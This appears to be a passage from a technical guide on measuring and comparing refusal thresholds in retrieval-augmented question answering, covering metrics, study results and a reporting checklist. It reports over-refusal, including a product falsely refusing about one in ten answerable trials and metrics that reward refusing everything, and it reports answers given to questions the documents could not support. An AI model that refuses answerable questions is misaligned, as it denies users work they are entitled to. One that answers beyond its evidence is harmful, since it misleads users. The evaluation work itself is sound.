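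2. Record the number of necessary passages, the distance from the question to those passages, and the number of reasonable readings. For a question about newer facts, use the new document that contains the answer.
3. Have two people label the readings and any specialist knowledge separately, without seeing the system's drafts or scores, and settle their disagreements.
4. Fix the boundaries between easy, medium and hard, and don't move them after seeing results.
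5. Where possible, make an unanswerable version of each question by deleting its evidence, and keep the original difficulty label. Check that related passages remain and that no other passage gives the answer.
6. Run a few unrelated systems on a separate batch of questions. If they fail no more often on hard questions than on easy ones, revise the definition on that batch, then label the test set afresh.
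7. Run the system under test with refusals turned off, and count its right and supported drafts at each level.

The last count determines how many hard questions the test needs. If the system answers 30% of hard questions correctly, 100 hard answerable questions yield only 30 correct drafts that it could falsely refuse. A false-refusal rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 96 correct drafts, or 320 hard answerable questions.

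## Comparing varying thresholds with a single threshold

An operator can use a labelled test set to check whether a varying threshold works better than a single one. The comparison is easy to get wrong because a rule that refuses more questions usually makes fewer errors, whether or not its threshold varies.

Salem and colleagues compared HG-CRC with an ordinary single threshold. Under the single threshold, the worst-served difficulty group exceeded the 10% error target in 70–96% of trials, but nearly all of HG-CRC's advantage disappeared when both rules had to answer the same share of questions.

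### Setting up a fair comparison

The rules should use the same drafts, support score and tuning labels, so that they differ only in how they decide:

1. Run the system on every test question with refusals turned off. Save each draft with its support score and difficulty estimates, and grade whether it is right and supported.
2. On separate labelled questions, tune three rules: a single threshold on the raw score, a single threshold on a score recalibrated with the difficulty estimates, and the varying threshold.
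3. Make all three answer the same number of test questions. For the varying threshold, raise or lower every question's threshold by the same amount. This step uses the test scores but not the grades.
4. Compare the error rates among answers, overall and at each difficulty level.

An operator with a limit on false refusals can compare varying thresholds with a single threshold at the same false-refusal rate instead of the same coverage. Counting false refusals requires graded answers, so it is best to match the rates on the tuning questions and then report the rates on the test questions.

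The comparison needs a baseline that applies a single threshold to a score recalibrated for question difficulty, because a varying threshold uses difficulty estimates and a threshold on the raw score does not. If the varying threshold beats the raw-score baseline but not the recalibrated one, separate thresholds add no benefit beyond that of the difficulty estimates. *SURE-RAG* (2026) estimates the probability that the passages support the answer, subtracts a weighted penalty for uncertainty and conflicting evidence, and applies one threshold to the result. The recalibrated baseline could subtract a penalty for question difficulty in the same way.

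If the operator has promised a separate error rate for each question type, the varying threshold should also be judged by whether it meets those rates. Its overall error rate may well be higher than the single threshold's, because it isn't designed to minimise overall error.

Matching coverage can change which method looks best. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared a plain threshold on an uncertainty score with models trained to refuse. At R-Tuning's coverage, the plain threshold had an average error rate of 23.6%, against 29.0% for R-Tuning. At the coverage of TruthRL, another trained method, the plain threshold's average error rate was 31.4%, against 28.1% for TruthRL.

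Rules that share drafts differ only on the questions that one answers and the other refuses. Suppose a varying rule and a single threshold each answer 400 of 500 test questions, including 30 that the other refuses. Only those 60 drafts affect the comparison, which is few enough for the operator to have people grade them. If 24 of the varying rule's 30 are right and 18 of the single threshold's 30 are, the varying rule gives 6 more right answers, and its error rate is 1.5 percentage points lower. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 answers either way, so it could be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the difference would be 12 answers with a margin of about 10, which is only just convincing.

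Comparing results from different models doesn't isolate the effect of a threshold. In 33 of the 40 configurations in Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* test, adding one search raised both the share of answerable questions attempted and the share of unanswerable questions correctly refused. Lowering a single threshold can increase attempts but can't also increase correct refusals. A varying threshold can increase both if it reorders the drafts well, so a comparison with a single threshold should look for both increases.

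### The evidence so far

No published study appears to have made this comparison in retrieval-grounded question answering. The matched test by Salem and colleagues comes closest, but it used multiple-choice questions without retrieval.

*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* provides some indirect evidence from search. On MuSiQue, the paper's learned score, which includes question length, averaged a success rate of 0.790 over all coverage levels, compared with 0.751 for the top similarity score alone. Removing question length reduced that 0.039 gain by only 0.012, so most of the gain came from making better use of the search scores.

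*ADAPT* (2026) compared fixed and adjusted thresholds in a system that decides whether to send a query to one of several specialist services. The fixed threshold was tuned with three services. With 14, it let 34–68% of off-topic queries through to a specialist. Overall accuracy was still only about 2 to 5 points lower than with a threshold adjusted for the number of services, because most test queries did belong with a specialist. The adjusted threshold was the same for every query at a given number of services, so the test supports updating a threshold when the number of services changes but doesn't show whether varying it by question difficulty helps.

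*Never Come Up Empty* (2025) varies a threshold from question to question in retrieval-grounded answering, but that threshold controls which passages the model receives rather than when the system refuses. If no passage clears the similarity cut-off, the system lowers the cut-off in steps of 0.1 until it finds a passage or reaches a minimum.

### What each metric leaves out

The **area under the accuracy-coverage curve** is the accuracy among answers, averaged over every coverage level from 0 to 100%. Random refusal should score close to the system's basic success rate, so the baseline differs from test to test. Across the five conditions in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, random refusal scored between 0.366 and 0.841. In the easiest condition, a score based on entropy reached 0.849, compared with 0.841 for random refusal. The learned score was far more useful in a harder condition,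 despite its lower area, because it reached 0.649 where random refusal got 0.402.

The average also includes coverage levels that the operator would never use. Suppose rule A is right on 95% of its answers at 20% coverage and 75% at 80% coverage, while rule B is right on 85% and 80%. Rule A has the higher average over these two points, but an operator who needs 80% coverage should choose rule B.

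**Reliable accuracy** is the share of a system's answers that are correct. A system that answers only one question in a thousand, and gets it right, scores 100%.

**Refusal F1.** Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, use this to test systems that search in several steps. They count a refusal as correct if the draft would have been wrong. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, recall is the share of wrong drafts that the system refused, and

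F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Refusing every question always gives a recall of 100%, and on hard questions it also gives high precision. The SelfAsk system answered only 10.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so refusing them all would give a precision of 89.6% and an F1 of 94.5%. The refusal method from Soudani and colleagues had an F1 of 93.8%. Based on the accuracy they report, refusing every question would have scored higher than their method with four of the five systems on MuSiQue, but lower with all five on PopQA, where the systems were more accurate. Papers that report refusal F1 should therefore also report the F1 for refusing every question.

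**Answer F1** measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. In *EverydayGPT*, Nahal (2026) varied the confidence threshold of a small question-answering system from 0.1 to 0.9. Answer F1 stayed between 0.213 and 0.226, and Nahal concludes that the system isn't sensitive to the threshold. But refusals rose sharply above 0.7.

Average F1 is so low here that losing answers to refusals barely changes it. If refusals score zero, refusing 6% of typical questions would account for the whole range in F1. If the system refused many more than that, either the refused answers overlapped little with the references or the average excluded refusals.

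The same system has a second threshold, which refuses a question if the distance to the nearest passage is more than 1.5. It wrongly refused "Define cross-entropy", at 1.52, but accepted an unrelated passage for "Who invented backpropagation?", at 1.48. No single threshold could get both right. One that varied with the type of question could, although two examples don't show that it would work in general.

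#### Scores with a confidence target

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target *t* in their instructions and penalise errors to match. The paper later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is the earlier cost rule with no penalty for refusing. The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 0.67.)

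Refusing every question scores zero, so a system with a negative score does worse by this standard than one that never answers. But systems that behave differently can get the same score. At *t* = 0.5, a system with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals gets 50 points, and so does one with 50 right answers and 50 refusals. The score also doesn't show whether the refusals were false, or whether they were on hard questions.

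A model won't necessarily follow a stated target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions without retrieval. At a target of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed refusals, which fell by 0.8 percentage points.

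An operator can't create a varying threshold just by writing "be 90% sure" in the prompt for hard questions and "be 50% sure" for easy ones. When Moon instead applied the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated estimate of the probability that each answer was right, coverage fell from 46% at a target of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when the same method was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at a target of 0.75, it scored worse than refusing every question.

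Training might solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses this kind of score as a reward to try to get one model to follow any target. Moon's results with a different method show why such a model should be tested on targets it wasn't trained on and with small changes to the prompt. A model trained on targets of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised its coverage at 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%.

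A comparison also needs to state its scoring scale, because the scale affects the size of the gap between methods. Moon also reports results on a scale where a refusal earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. At *t* = 0.9, the same gap between two methods is 0.063 on the penalty scale and 0.006 on this one.

### Difficulty and the mix of questions

An overall false-refusal rate can hide a large difference between easy and hard questions. Suppose a test has 400 easy and 100 hard questions that the system could answer correctly, and one rule refuses 10 of the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones. The false-refusal rate is 10% overall, but 2.5% for easy questions and 40% for hard ones. Another rule with the same overall rate might refuse 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones, which is 10% of each group.

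Refusal figures also depend on how many unanswerable questions the test contains. Suppose a gate refuses 5% of answerable questions (false refusals) and 40% of unanswerable ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 questions.

| Unanswerable questions | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals that are correct | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (half) | 200 | 25 | 89% | 55% |
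| 50 (one in twenty) | 20 | 47.5 | 30% | 34% |

The gate performs equally well in both rows. Many test sets have a much higher share of unanswerable questions than live traffic does, so a gate that is right in 89% of its refusals in a paper might be wrong in most of them after release. The 5% and 40% rates carry over to live traffic better, provided the questions of each kind are similar. An operator can use them to recalculate the other columns for the expected mix.

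### A test of commercial systems

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial products in August 2026. They gave each product the same 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and asked every question three times. For 18 questions, the document did not contain the answer. The researchers had not planned this, but they kept those questions to test whether each system would refuse.

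The penalised score below gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a refusal. Any answer to a gap question counts as wrong, even if it is true.

| System | Right answers, all questions | Refused | Right among answers | Gap questions answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
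| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The three have nearly the same reliable accuracy. Gemini has the most right answers because it almost never refuses, but it answered 53 of the 54 gap trials. OpenAI comes first with a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%, and Gemini falls to last with a penalty of 9. In its list of failure types, the paper reports that 0–98% of gap questions were answered, depending on the answering policy, but the lowest rate it measured was 16.7%, the figure in its abstract and conclusion.

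Gemini's fall depends on whether it may answer from memory. Of Gemini's 53 answers to gap questions, 33 were true. If those counted as right, its score with a penalty of 9 would be about 0.70, above CustomGPT.ai's score of about 0.67. An operator who allows answers from memory would therefore rank the products differently from one who doesn't.

CustomGPT.ai also refused 289 times when the corpus contained the answer, or in about one in ten of those trials. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no citations. Although Do Rosario and colleagues describe such refusals as correct handling of a retrieval gap, a user who knows the document is in the corpus would call them false. In the other 31 cases, the system refused despite having citations, but citations show only that the search found something, not necessarily the answer. In pilot runs, the answer was in the retrieved text for a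 third of the product's failures.

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They have released their logs, and their product doesn't lead on the penalised score, but they designed a test in which the products differ mainly in how often they refuse, and theirs refuses most. They also instructed OpenAI and Gemini to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but could not do the same for CustomGPT.ai because its platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each request. If anything, this makes Gemini's result look worse. The difference between Gemini and the others is too large to be chance, but CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI did not meaningfully differ, answering 3 and 4 of the 18 gap questions respectively.

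### Errors in grading

Automatic judges make mistakes, and these can distort a comparison of thresholds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for them. If *q*₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

apparent accuracy = true accuracy × *q*₁ + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − *q*₀)

and solving for the true figure gives

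true accuracy = (apparent accuracy + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A rule whose answers are 80% right will appear to be 78% right, and one whose answers are 90% right will appear to be 84% right, so a 10-point difference will be measured as 6 points.

A judge may also be worse on hard questions. This matters here because a varying threshold changes how many hard questions the system answers. Suppose 80% of the answers given under each of two rules are right. The judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers from the first rule but 50% from the second, whose errors are mostly on hard questions. The second rule will then appear 4 points better than the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one estimate of the judge's error for every system in a comparison, especially when the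 results are close. An operator should check the judge against people separately for easy and hard questions.

Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than their agreement with people. The three judges that Do Rosario and colleagues used were unanimous on 98.9% of answers, but each came from the same model family as one of the systems. When some votes were still missing, 12 grades differed from the final panel's, and 10 of those earlier grades had gone against CustomGPT.ai.

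#### Hedged and partial answers

A reply such as "It was probably 1969, but the passages don't confirm it" could count as an answer or a refusal. In one set of Moon's tests, 12.7% of replies openly refused in the first sentence, and another 7.7% amounted to refusals but didn't say so in the first sentence. A grader that looked only for phrases like "I abstain" at the start would have missed more than a third of the refusals. For one model, the refusal rate was 20% by one counting method and 1% by the other.

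Judges can also give refusals too much credit. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised replies, found that judges sometimes scored a refusal above the minimum because it included related facts or a description of what was missing.

Partial answers need their own label. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents decline to act when they should, the judge at first missed cases where an agent did the safe part of a task and declined the rest. After the researchers revised the judge's instructions, its labels differed from the human majority's on 4 of 200 replies, each time marking a refusal where people did not. Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 replies as full, partial or no refusal, then used half to improve their judge and half to test it. An operator can do the same with fewer replies.

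When software enforces the threshold, its log already lists the questions it refused, so only the replies that passed the threshold need this kind of grading.

### Small difficulty groups

The 40% false-refusal rate in the earlier example came from 100 hard questions, so it is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 20 hard questions, the uncertainty would be about 21 points. Asking each question several times doesn't make up for having few questions. CustomGPT.ai answered 9 of 54 gap trials, but the trials were 18 questions asked three times each, and all 9 answers came from the same 3 questions. Treating the 54 trials as separate gives a range of 9–29% for the true rate, while using the 18 questions gives about 4–41%.

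Reporting only the worst group makes chance differences look larger. Suppose a system answers 30 questions in each of five groups, and its true error rate is 10% in all of them. At least one group will still show an error rate of 20% or more about a third of the time. An operator who tightened the threshold for that group would add false refusals for no reason.

The worst group's error rate can also improve because the system has stopped answering. Salem and colleagues point out that the measure they use leaves out any group in which every question is refused. A rule can therefore remove its worst group from the calculation by refusing every question in it, so evaluations need to report each group's coverage alongside the error rate.

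### What to report

The table lists the minimum a reader needs to judge whether a varying threshold was worth using. The figures should cover all three rules: the single threshold on the raw score, the single threshold on the recalibrated score, and the varying threshold.

| Report | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Permitted source | Whether "answerable" refers to the corpus, the retrieved passages or the model's memory |
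| Test questions | Number of answerable and unanswerable questions at each difficulty level, and the mix expected in live use |
| Tuning | The score, the difficulty estimates, and the number of labelled questions used to tune each rule |
| Coverage and error rate among answers | Overall and at each difficulty level, with all rules at the same overall coverage |
| False-refusal rate | At each difficulty level, with the number of right and supported drafts that it is based on |
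| Correct refusals | Share of unanswerable questions refused at each difficulty level |
| Penalised score | At two or more confidence targets, with the scores for answering everything and refusing everything |
| Disagreements between rules | Number of drafts that only one rule released, and how many of them were right and supported |
| Grading | The judge's error rates on easy and hard questions, and how it counted hedged and partial answers |
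| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for every rate and for the differences between rules, based on separate questions, not repeated runs |
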